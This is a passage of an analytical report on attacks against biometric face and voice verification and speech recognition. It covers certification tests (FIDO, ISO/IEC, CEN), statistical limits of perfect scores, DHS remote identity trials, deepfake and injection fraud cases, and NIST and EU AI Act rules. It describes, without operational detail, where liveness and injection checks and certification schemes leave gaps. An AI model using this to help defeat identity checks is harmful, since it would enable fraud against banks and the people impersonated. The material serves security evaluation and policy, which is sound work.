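TransferBreaker clearly helps against an attacker who has only the public model. It also reduces accuracy on ordinary recordings less than adversarial training does, with an average word error rate of 18.9% instead of 20.3%, but training Whisper's medium version takes 1.8 times as long.

The defence makes almost no difference against the other two attackers. The researchers did not repeat their training runs to measure random variation, so the gap between 45.0% and 43.1% could be due to chance. On the six models they tested with both kinds of attack, replacing the public model with an imitation raised the word error rate from about 24% to 43%. An attacker needs only public speech recordings and the published method to build such an imitation.

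The researchers tested only untargeted attacks on audio files, with a change computed separately for each recording. They argue that a strong enough guarantee against all errors would also prevent an attacker from forcing a chosen transcription, but they acknowledge that they provide no such guarantee and did not test targeted attacks. More than a quarter of the words were still wrong under the weakest attack, so an attacker who needs only to change a "no" into a "yes" might still succeed.

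## How products are tested and certified

A bank that buys a face verification product rarely has the staff to test it against attacks beforehand. It relies on laboratories that test products by a published method, and on certification schemes that set a pass mark. Unlike most of the research described so far, these tests cover the whole product at the threshold its developer chose.

### A laboratory evaluation, step by step

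The FIDO Alliance publishes its procedure in detail and uses the same attack test in two certification programmes, one for the biometric part of devices that people use to log in, such as phones, and one for face verification in remote identity checks. The details below come from version 4.1 of the requirements, dated January 2025.

The laboratory first enrols 15 people of different ages and both sexes. It then chooses 14 types of attack, six from a simpler group called Level A and eight from Level B. It must tailor four of the Level B types to the technology under test. Attacks of one type share a production method, so silicone masks and paper masks count as two types. For each type, the laboratory makes one false face per person, 210 in all. It checks that each is a usable likeness, for example by showing it to another face verification system without a liveness check.

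Testers then present each false face ten times, for 150 transactions per type and 2,100 in total. A transaction can include several attempts and ends when the product accepts or rejects the person. The vendor sets the threshold beforehand. If the product can't capture a usable picture of the false face, the laboratory doesn't count this as an error.

To pass the face verification programme, a product may accept at most 10 of the 150 transactions for each type (a limit of 7%) and at most 84 of the 2,100 overall (4%). The programme for login devices has no overall limit, and its lower levels allow 22 of 150 (15%).

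A product can pass and still have a serious weakness. For example, it passes if it accepts 10 of the 150 transactions with silicone masks. If every mask is equally likely to be accepted, an attacker succeeds in 6.7% of transactions and has a 29% chance of succeeding at least once in the five transactions that FIDO allows for a remote identity check. But the test uses each mask ten times, so all ten errors could come from one mask that worked every time. In that case, one person in 15 would have no protection against this attack, and a limit on attempts would not help them.

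The laboratory also has to give the vendor its recipes and materials "well in advance of testing", which lets the vendor prepare for each attack. NIST kept six of its nine attack types secret to prevent this.

### Fooling the detector and the matcher together

The rate that FIDO limits is the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR). It comes from ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing presentation attack detection, and it applies to complete systems. The laboratory calculates it separately for each attack type:

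IAPAR = attack transactions accepted as the target person / all attack transactions of that type

The APCER is the share of attacks that the liveness detector accepts, while the IAPAR is the share that the detector accepts and that also match the victim. Suppose the detector accepts 30 of 150 mask presentations as live, and the matcher accepts 9 of those 30. The APCER is 20%, but the product passes because its IAPAR is 6%. If the masks looked more like the victim, the IAPAR could rise to 20% without any change in the product, so the laboratory has to check the quality of each false face.

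The IAPAR can also be higher than the APCER, because a transaction may include several attempts. If a perfect likeness has an independent 5% chance of passing the detector on each of three attempts, it succeeds in 14% of transactions.

FIDO tests ordinary errors separately, on 25 people at Level 1 of the face verification programme and 100 people at Level 2. The size of the group limits how low a false accept rate the test can establish. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs. If no pair matches, FIDO takes 1.61/4,950, or about one in 3,000, as the upper limit on the rate at 80% confidence. By the same rule, a laboratory would need about 1,800 people to support a claim of one in a million.

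Version 5.0 of the requirements increases the number of people at Level 2 and lowers the limits for false acceptance and false rejection, according to Biometric Update's account of Stephanie Schuckers' talk in October 2026. The changes are meant to align the requirements more closely with NIST SP 800-63, the US digital identity guidelines. The changes she described concern ordinary errors, not attacks.

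### Tests for injected data

Version 4.1 does not require anyone to attempt an injection attack. The vendor documents its protections, and the laboratory checks the documentation. ISO/IEC 30107 excludes injection attacks because it covers only attacks presented to a sensor.

The European standards body CEN responded to this gap in November 2024 with a technical specification, CEN/TS 18099. iTeh's catalogue entry, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, describes it as provisional and initially valid for three years. The specification excludes presentation attacks and the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms. Device attestation depends on cryptographic signatures, so a product could pass even if its attestation is badly built.

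An international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, was still in preparation in October 2026. Its first working draft, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), builds on the CEN document. The draft distinguishes what the attacker injects, such as a deepfake, from how he injects it, such as through a virtual camera. It sets three levels:

| Level | Kinds of false data | Injection methods | Time for the evaluation |
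|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None required | None required | The developer's own declaration, or two to three days at an evaluation centre |
| Substantial | At least 10 | At least 2 | 25 person-days |
| High | At least 15 | At least 3 | At least 30 person-days |

Under the draft, a product fails if the laboratory gets one attack through and can repeat it, unless the attack is too difficult to count at that level. This is stricter than FIDO's limit of 7% successful attacks, and it suits injection because an attacker can resend a working file unchanged. The laboratory also runs at least 300 genuine transactions, since a product that rejected everybody would stop every attack. The draft recommends a rejection rate of no more than 15% for genuine users.

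To decide whether an attack counts, the laboratory awards points for the effort of developing it and of repeating it. In this invented example, testers alter a face picture by optimisation until the product matches it to the victim. The points for each entry are the draft's:

| Criterion | Developing the attack | Repeating the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under 25 days: 6 | Under one day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
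| Information about the product | Sensitive: 4 | Public: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Access to the product | Moderate: 2 | Moderate: 2 |
| Access to the victim's face | Easy: 0 | Easy: 0 |
| Human supervision | None: 0 | None: 0 |
| Total | 17 | 7 |

The attack scores 24 points. At the Substantial level, a product fails if the laboratory finds a repeatable attack that scores 39 points or fewer. A repeatable attack that scores 40 or more is classed as "residual risk", and the product passes even though the attack succeeded.

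### Whether laboratories try adversarial examples

The picture in this example would cause the product to fail, but laboratories don't have to include it in their tests. The face attacks listed in ISO/IEC's draft include replays, edited images, face re-enactment, morphs, deepfakes and synthetic faces, and the voice attacks include synthesis, conversion and mimicry. The draft doesn't name optimised adversarial examples, but its definition of a modified sample is broad enough to include them, and its lists are not exhaustive.

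Evaluators also have limited time. If an optimised picture took 20 working days to develop, it would take up four fifths of the time for a Substantial evaluation, which also has to cover at least nine other kinds of false data and the written report.

The four documents compare as follows:

| Document | What it tests | What it leaves out | Optimised adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | False faces and voices shown to a sensor | Injected data | Patterns worn in front of a camera are within its scope, altered files are not |
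| FIDO, version 4.1 | 14 types of presentation attack | Injection, apart from a check of the vendor's documentation | A laboratory might choose a worn pattern, but the test focuses on attacks that need little expertise |
| CEN/TS 18099 | Injected data | Presentation attacks and cryptographic mechanisms | Altered files are within its scope |
| ISO/IEC 25456, first draft | Injected data | Presentation attacks and cryptographic mechanisms | Altered files fit the definitions, but the lists of examples don't name them |

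FIDO's quality check could also lead a laboratory to discard patterned glasses as a poor likeness before trying them on the product they were made to fool. This could happen if the laboratory checks its false faces on a different system, because the glasses may not fool that one.

A certificate is therefore weak evidence that a product resists adversarial examples unless the buyer can see which attacks the laboratory used. Under FIDO's rules, the laboratory may send its report only to the vendor and to FIDO, so the buyer has to ask the vendor for it. These standards cover only biometric systems, so they don't apply to speech recognition.

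### What a perfect score can prove

In 2026, software from the Indian company HyperVerge rejected all 630 injection attempts in a test by BixeLab, an Australian laboratory. The test followed Level 2 of CEN/TS 18099, according to Biometric Update's *HyperVerge passes BixeLab IAD and Level 3 PAD evaluations*, which cites the laboratory's letters of confirmation.

A result of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that n attempts all fail is

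(1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has probability p of getting through, the chance that none of n attempts succeeds falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, for large n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 630 attempts, 3/n is about 0.48%. A product with a higher true rate would let at least one attempt through in more than 95% of such tests, so a test in which none gets through makes such a rate unlikely.

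The bound applies to the whole mixture of attacks that the laboratory tried. It is weaker for any part of that mixture, because fewer attempts support it. BixeLab tested three platforms (Android, iOS and the web). If it had used ten attack types and divided its attempts equally, the bounds would be:

| Part of the test | Attempts, none successful | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 630 | 0.48% |
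| One platform | 210 | 1.4% |
| One attack type | 63 | 4.8% |
| One attack type on one platform | 21 | 14% |

An attacker can use the type of attack that works best instead of choosing at random from the laboratory's mixture, so the bound for a single type is closer to what a bank needs to know. If one type had a true success rate of 4.7% and the other nine never worked, the average would be 0.47%, and the laboratory would still see no successes in about one in 20 such tests.

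Even these bounds may be too low because the attempts are probably not independent. Injecting one deepfake nine times gives much less information than injecting nine deepfakes of different people. If the 630 attempts came from 70 videos and every repeat gave the same result, the bound for the whole test would be 3/70, or 4.3%.

The bound applies only to the attack types that the laboratory tried, and more attempts with those types would tighten it without extending it to others. The formula assumes that future attacks resemble the sample, but a new face-swapping program may produce videos unlike any that the laboratory tested.

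A second perfect score is also limited by the number of attempts. Biometric Update's *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* reports that version 3.38 of Idemia's capture software stopped all 900 attempts with ten kinds of false data. The upper bound on the attack success rate is therefore 0.33% overall, and about 3.3% for each kind if the laboratory divided the attempts equally. The software wrongly rejected only 2 of 300 genuine transactions, so it did not stop the attacks by rejecting users indiscriminately. In a separate test with physical objects, including silicone masks, HyperVerge's product correctly classified all 150 attacks but rejected 4% of genuine transactions. Every genuine participant was accepted at least once in several attempts.

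Fewer than a dozen companies had announced an independent assessment under the European specification by the time of Idemia's result. ISO/IEC's draft lets the developer decide whether to publish the report, and a company has little reason to announce a failure. The published perfect scores therefore don't show how many products fail.

### The US government's remote identity tests

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran its liveness tests as part of two larger programmes, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD) and its successor, the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) of 2025. In both, DHS compared products side by side at its Maryland Test Facility and split a remote identity check into three tasks: deciding whether the identity document is genuine, whether the selfie matches the portrait on the document, and whether the selfie shows a live person. The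 figures here come from trade press accounts of the department's webinars and published results.

The earlier programme found large differences between products. In the matching test, many systems struggled to extract a face from a rotated document, and most had trouble setting a threshold that gave the intended false match rate, according to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*. In the liveness test, two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The median error rate for screens and printouts was 2%, but one system's was 88%, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Error rates also varied considerably with the model of smartphone.

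DHS summarised the 2025 results in a webinar on 30 September 2026. Biometric Update's *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* gives these figures:

| Task | Median success rate for genuine users | Share of attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the document | 79% | 87% of fraudulent documents (median system) |
| Matching the selfie to the document | 99% | 99.99% of impostors, in more than 7.8 million attempts |
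| Checking for a live person | 96% | 53% of presentations with the most successful type of attack (median system) |

DHS also reported that about one in four genuine users failed to complete the whole process. The three medians multiply to 75% (0.79 × 0.99 × 0.96), so DHS may have calculated this figure from separate tests instead of counting people who went through all three steps.

A prepared attacker can get past the matching step despite its 99.99% figure. Someone whose forged document carries his own portrait will match it and pass as live, so only the document check can stop him, and the median system missed 13% of forgeries. Someone with the victim's real document and a good copy of her face passes the document check and the matcher, which leaves only the liveness check. There, the median system missed 47% of attempts using the most successful attack. That system would exceed FIDO's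 7% limit if a laboratory used the same attack, unless most of the copies didn't match the victim.

Results differed widely within each task:

- For selfie matching, Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* counts 16 vendors and 1,632 volunteers. Ten systems met all the minimum requirements and five met the stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Some already failed at cropping the portrait from the document.
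- For document checks, one of seven systems met the security target and a different one met the goal for genuine users, as Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports.
- For liveness, Identy.io says that it supplied an active system that accepted no attacks, presumably the unnamed one in the earlier table of RIVR results. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports the claim.

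The median of 2% in RIVTD covers screens and printouts, while the 47% missed in RIVR covers whichever attack worked best, so the difference does not show that products got worse.

### The extension to deepfakes and AI-generated documents

On 21 September 2026, DHS announced a second round of testing, RIVR-2. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) describes it as an explicit extension to deepfakes and AI-generated IDs. The three existing tasks remain, and deepfake detection becomes the first test in an experimental series called RIVR-X. DHS plans to hold evaluations about twice a year.

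The document test uses genuine and counterfeit documents photographed with smartphones. *Inside DHS's RIVR* (Singal, 2026) also describes this method. Some pictures are blurred, rotated or distorted by perspective. Developers get no sample images, so they can't tune their software to the collection as they could with FIDO's recipes. To count as high-performing, a system may accept at most 10% of fraudulent documents and reject at most 10% of genuine ones, and the goal for both is 1%. The median system of 2025 would exceed the 10% limit for fraudulent documents. Testing on digitally generated or manipulated documents is voluntary, so vendors with weak products can skip it.

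DHS scores processing errors under a rule it calls "failure is suspicious". An error on a forged document counts as a detection, and an error on a genuine one counts as a false rejection. A system can therefore get credit for detecting a forgery it merely failed to read, but frequent read failures will also raise its false rejection rate.

A good score in the deepfake test will mean more if the software also has to check how the video reached it, because software can't detect a replay of a genuine selfie check from the video alone.

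## What the weaknesses mean for identity and access systems

How much a weak face or voice check matters depends on whether an attacker can get a manipulated input to it, and on how often he can try. The four main uses differ widely in both respects:

| Setting | What the attacker controls | How easily he can try again | What else stands in his way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocking a phone or laptop | What the sensor sees, once he has the device | A few tries before the device asks for a PIN or password | Getting hold of the device |
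| Opening an account remotely | The phone, the camera feed and the connection | Under new names, on new devices and at other companies | The document check and limits on new accounts |
| Telephone banking | Every sound on the line | By calling again or trying another customer | Codes, security questions, staff and transfer limits |
| Border gate | His own face and sometimes the passport photograph | In person, once per journey | Border guards, a sealed camera and the risk of arrest |

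Biometric Update's *New deepfake tool shows why face alone is no longer proof* points out that criminals who defeat one company's automated check can often adapt the method to other companies' checks that use similar products and prompts. A stolen laptop, by contrast, gives access to one person's data.

### Unlocking a phone or laptop

Windows Hello lets people log in to a Windows computer with their face, a fingerprint or a PIN. Microsoft's *Windows Hello Spoofing Vulnerability* (2025) is the public entry for a flaw in it, CVE-2025-26644. Microsoft attributed the flaw to "inadequate detection or handling of adversarial input perturbations", which are changes made to an input to mislead the software.

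The attacker had to be at the computer or already have local access to it, but did not need an account or the owner's help. Microsoft rated the attack as complex and gave it a severity of 5.1 out of 10. Microsoft released updates for Windows 10, Windows 11 and two versions of Windows Server. On the day of publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation.

The entry gives no method and does not specify whether the flaw involved faces or fingerprints, so we can't tell whether the misleading input was a computed pattern, like those in the laboratory experiments, or something much simpler. The entry is evidence that a widely used product had this type of weakness, but not that anyone used it to break into a computer. The iPhone 11 tests in Wang and colleagues' survey were also research.

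Requiring an attacker to have the device protects strongly against strangers on the internet, but much less against a partner, flatmate or colleague, who can get hold of it more easily and may also have plenty of photographs of the owner.

### Opening an account remotely

Banks must verify their customers' identities, a duty known as "know your customer" (KYC), and many do so using a selfie and a photo of an identity document. Because the applicant supplies the camera, injecting video is easier here than in the other three settings. Real-world attacks are also best documented in this setting.

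In November 2024, FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, issued an alert about deepfakes aimed at financial institutions. Reports of suspected deepfakes had been rising since 2023, and America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN issues alert on deepfakes targeting financial institutions* quotes the alert as singling out fraudulent identity documents. Criminals had used accounts opened with such documents to funnel money, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2024). The reports of deepfakes record suspicions, and banks can only report what they notice. Using a forged document also may not require fooling a face matcher, since the forger can put his own portrait on it.

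Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud* reports 8,065 attempts to get injected deepfakes past the face liveness checks that one institution used for loan applications. The security company Group-IB recorded the attempts between January and August 2025, at a rate of about 33 a day. Group-IB sells fraud protection, and its figure doesn't show how many attempts succeeded.

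Criminals can also buy tools for defeating identity checks. MIT Technology Review examined 22 public Telegram channels and groups that offered stolen biometric data and software for getting past KYC checks, according to Biometric Update's *KYC bypass tools sold on Telegram to defeat biometric checks*. Binance, BBVA and Revolut, which the sellers named as targets, said they knew of such attempts. Nobody knows how often the tools work, because companies may not notice a successful attack or may report it only much later. Eric Huber of TD Bank calls the AI threat real in American Banker's *$300 AI tool kits let criminals bypass bank security*. Okunytė's August 2026 article *Researchers uncover Android toolkit built to fool live identity checks* describes another toolkit, which makes fake photographs and videos appear to come from a phone's live camera.

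A research talk in November 2026 suggests that many products would be vulnerable to such tools. Dan Borgogno and Javier Bernardo spent eight months testing eight banking and finance apps and five biometric software kits for Android phones. *Biometric authentication and how to bypass it* (Laskov, 2026) summarises their results, reporting that all thirteen were vulnerable to at least one bypass. A bank can't infer from these results how often an ordinary criminal would succeed, or whether its other checks would catch him afterwards.

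None of these reports describes a face picture altered by optimisation. The criminals use stolen images, deepfakes and injected video to present a likeness of the person they are impersonating. This takes less work than computing an adversarial example and requires no knowledge of the matcher. But an attacker who can inject a deepfake can also inject an optimised picture, so attackers could switch methods if detectors became good at catching deepfakes.

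Other controls can still stop a fraudster after a false face has passed. In *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?*, Haider recommends low limits on new accounts and a further check before the first large withdrawal. He works for a company that sells identity checks, but this advice doesn't depend on any product. He also cites two of FinCEN's warning signs: a third-party webcam plugin during a live check, and a device or location that doesn't fit the identity document. In suspicious cases, staff can ask for a new picture from another device, call a phone number they have confirmed separately, or invite the applicant to a branch.

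### Telephone banking, and frauds that deceive people

On the telephone, a bank receives only sound, and the caller controls all of it. In experiments, cloned voices had considerable success against speaker verification. Gaurav Kulkarni, a security manager at Microsoft, describes in TechTarget's *Deepfakes are killing biometric trust* getting past a "production-grade" voice authentication system in an authorised test, using voices synthesised from public recordings. He doesn't name the product or give the number of attempts, so his account confirms that the attack can work on a real system but doesn't show how often it succeeds.

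The best-known thefts with cloned voices deceived people rather than automated systems. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) describes how criminals stole 95 million euros from Fideuram, the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo. In February 2026, Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with a foreign transaction. A caller using the cloned voice of a senior lawyer then confirmed the request, and the chairman told his finance department to make the transfers.

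Reuters relies on two unnamed sources, and their figures leave a gap, since about 53 million euros recovered and 36 million missing add up to 89 million. No biometric model took part in the decision. A perfect speaker verifier on the bank's customer line would not have prevented the theft, but calling the chief executive back on a known number probably would have. The same applies to the Hong Kong case, in which an employee transferred about $25 million in 2024 after a video call with fake colleagues. Counting such cases as biometric failures would exaggerate how often criminals have defeated a matcher.

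Attackers can still get around a biometric check by deceiving people. TechTarget quotes Brian Behe, an executive at a security company, who warns that many failures happen through account recovery and help desks. If an employee will reset an account for anyone who sounds convincing, the attacker never has to pass the voice matcher, and a bank that tests only the matcher will miss this weakness.

### Border gates

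At an automated gate, a traveller can't inject video without tampering with the equipment. He can change how his face looks, but a guard may notice patterned glasses or a projector, and a failed attempt can lead to arrest rather than just an error message. The evidence for attacks with adversarial patterns and light comes from experiments.

Travellers have passed through real border gates using passports with morphed photographs. The issuing country signs the data on the passport's chip, including the portrait, so the gate can check that the picture hasn't been changed since. The signature also makes a morph look trustworthy, because the passport office did issue it. Protection is therefore most useful at the office that takes or accepts the photograph, and a better camera at the gate would help little.

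### NIST's rules for logging in

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (NIST SP 800-63B-4; Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, July 2025) sets out the US government's rules for logging in to its online services. Private companies can choose to follow the rules, which don't cover physical access such as doors.

The guidelines allow biometrics only together with a physical authenticator the user has, such as a phone or security key that holds a secret cryptographic key. Someone with a perfect copy of the user's face would still need the authenticator. One reason Temoshok and colleagues give is that the false match rate (FMR) "does not account for active impersonation attacks". They also point out that a face is not a secret, since anyone can photograph it, and that few systems can revoke and replace a stolen biometric as they would a password.

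The rules require face systems to have presentation attack detection and forbid comparison by voice. They also require a false match rate (FMR) of at most one in 10,000 for every demographic group. They recommend that the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of attacks that get past the whole system, be below 0.07. The rules don't cover a bank's telephone line, so the ban doesn't stop a bank from comparing voices there.

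The guidelines also limit consecutive failures. After 10 failures, the system must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and after 100 it must switch the biometric off. The limits are 5 and 50 for systems without adequate presentation attack detection. Agencies may set stricter limits. The user must always have an alternative that doesn't involve biometrics.

Temoshok and colleagues recommend comparing the biometric on the user's device, because an attack on a central server could affect many more people. If a server does the comparison, it must first authenticate the sensor or the device that contains it, and the biometric data must travel over a protected connection.

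### What a 7% limit allows over several attempts

If each attempt has an independent 7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%, and in ten attempts it is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. An attacker who has the victim's phone and a good copy of her face would have roughly an even chance of success before the first compulsory delay. The other 90 attempts would take at least 45 minutes, and his chance over all 100 would be 99.9%. An ordinary stranger showing his own face, at an FMR of one in 10,000, would have a 0.1% chance in ten attempts and a 1% chance in 100. The retry limits therefore protect far better against ordinary strangers than against prepared attackers.

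Real attempts are not independent, because they usually involve the same mask, the same victim and the same software. If a mask fails because its material reflects light in the wrong way, it will probably fail again a minute later. The average of 7% can hide very different situations, as these invented cases show:

| How the average of 7% arises | Success within 5 attempts | Within 10 | Within 100 |
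|---|---|---|---|
| Every false face has a 7% chance each time | 30% | 52% | 99.9% |
| Half have a 14% chance, and the rest never work | 26% | 39% | 50% |
| 7% always work, and the rest never do | 7% | 7% | 7% |

For a given average success rate, an attacker who keeps retrying one false face is less likely to succeed at least once if some faces work better than others. But if each face either always works or always fails, a retry limit achieves nothing. A laboratory could distinguish these cases by reporting how often each false face succeeded, not just the average.

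An attacker who learns from failed attempts could do better than 52%, perhaps by changing the lighting, tilting the mask or bringing a second one. The limits count consecutive failures, so the count presumably resets when the owner logs in. A flatmate could then make nine attempts every evening without triggering the delay, as long as the owner logs in in between.

### NIST's rules for proving identity remotely

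Before someone can log in with a phone or key, the organisation has to establish who he is and link the device to him. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements*, part of the companion volume SP 800-63A-4, covers this step. Its rules are stricter in several respects:

| Subject | Logging in | Proving identity remotely |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR) | At most one in 10,000 | At most one in 10,000 |
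| False non-match rate (FNMR) | Below 5% recommended | At most 1% required |
| IAPAR below 0.07 | Recommended | Required |
| Injected data | Checking the sensor and device recommended, and authenticating one of them required if a server compares | Controls that help confirm a genuine sensor required, such as detecting virtual cameras |
| Signs of forgery in the media | No equivalent rule for login | Analysis of all submitted media required |

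The stricter limit on attacks makes sense because a new applicant has no trusted device yet to serve as the physical authenticator. Retry limits on an existing account don't help, since the attacker can apply again under another name. If 1,000 applications with false faces each had a 7% chance of success, about 70 would get through on average, whether or not the attempts were independent. The 7% limit covers only presentation attacks, so it can't be used to estimate how many injected videos would succeed.

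NIST acknowledges that all types of remote identity proofing are "in some way vulnerable" to injected and forged media, and that liveness checks help but are not sufficient. It recommends device attestation but does not require it. An employee who conducts the check by video must make unpredictable requests, such as asking applicants to move an object between the camera and their face. Live face-swapping software may have trouble redrawing a face behind a moving object.

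Some of the rules would help a buyer who can't see a laboratory's confidential report. Providers must publish at least a summary of their biometric test results. They must also document which forged media they used to test their detectors and how many fakes the detectors missed, and must provide this information on request to the organisations that rely on them.

No demographic group may have error rates more than 25% worse than the whole population's. This limit is demanding, given that NIST found a 200-fold difference between two groups for one algorithm, although that was in one-to-many searches. If a system met the limit, an attacker would gain much less by choosing a victim from a group with higher error rates.

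Other requirements limit the damage when a false applicant succeeds. The provider must send a notice to the person's confirmed address that somebody has proved an identity in her name, and explain how to dispute it. It should also check whether someone has recently moved the phone number to another device.

These rules will take time to reach existing products. The Kantara Initiative, a US certification body, now assesses services against both volumes, but certificates under the previous revision remain valid. Their holders can wait until their next three-yearly assessment to move to the new revision, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. Buyers therefore need to check which revision a certificate covers, because the requirements on injection are new.

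### The European Union's AI Act

Unlike NIST's guidelines, the AI Act of 2024 is binding on private companies, and it mentions adversarial examples. Article 15 requires any system the Act classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, the developer must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained models and inputs designed to make the model err. These three categories cover most of the attacks on models described in earlier sections, but the article sets no maximum attack success rate.

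But the duty doesn't apply to most face and speaker verification. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification, which identifies people without their active involvement, typically from a distance. The list excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as the one-to-one comparison that unlocks a phone, opens a bank account or checks a caller's voice. The preamble justifies the exemption by verification's smaller effect on people's fundamental rights, which has little to do with how easily an attacker can fool the system.

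It is less clear whether the list covers border gates. It includes systems that authorities use to recognise or identify people in border control, but not the verification of travel documents. A gate that only compares a traveller with their passport is probably exempt, while one that also searches a database of faces may not be. Speech recognition is not listed in its own right, but a recogniser could fall under Article 15 as part of a listed use, such as a system that classifies emergency calls.

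Even the systems on the list have more time to comply, because the EU postponed the duties for them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. The Council of the EU approved the change on 29 June 2026 (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*), and it took effect on 27 July (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). One purpose was to have technical standards ready in time, according to Biometric Update's *EU pushes AI Act deadlines for high-risk systems, including biometrics*. Developers will need such standards because "appropriate" robustness is hard to test without an agreed set of attacks.

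### Whether to rely on biometrics at a distance

Critics of remote biometrics argue that a face or voice is a poor credential because other people can copy it and its owner can't change it. Kulkarni, the security manager quoted by TechTarget, expects a shift towards keeping the comparison on the user's device, where a face or fingerprint unlocks a cryptographic key, which then proves the user's identity to the service. An attacker who copies the face would also have to steal the device. NIST prescribes a similar arrangement, and the evidence supports it well, because remote attackers can send thousands of false videos for what a few stolen phones would cost.

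People who don't yet have a trusted device, or who have lost theirs, are harder to verify. A key on a phone proves that the same phone is being used again, but not whose phone it is, so somebody has to compare the applicant with an identity document at least once. Doing this in an office avoids injected video, but it is expensive for the organisation and difficult for people who live far away or can't travel. Some governments, meanwhile, have made biometric checks mandatory. Vietnam has required biometric authentication for bank transfers above 10 million dong (about $380) since 2024, Biometric Update reports.

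Supporters of remote checks therefore propose combining them with other evidence. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) recommends better injection detection, together with monitoring that links identity signals across channels. Group-IB makes a similar proposal, though it sells products in this area. A face check is useful in such a combination because it stops nearly all unprepared impostors and forces the others to obtain a likeness of the victim and a way to present it.

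The benefit of a second check depends on whether the two checks fail independently. If a face check lets through 7% of attacks and an independent second check lets through 10%, only 0.7% pass both. But if the second check examines the phone's location and software, and the attacker's modified phone can falsify those as well as the camera feed, every attack that passes the first check may also pass the second, and 7% still succeed. A call to a number confirmed years ago, or a letter to a known address, is harder to defeat from the same phone.

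A remote face match should not be enough to open or recover a valuable account, and the case against relying on voice is stronger. Organisations still have reason to keep remote face checks, because many applicants have no practical alternative and the checks stop unsophisticated fraud. A bank can accept a face match for an account with a low limit and ask for independent evidence before it raises the limit. Account recovery needs the same caution, because if a selfie is enough to replace a lost key, an attacker can fake the selfie instead of stealing the key.
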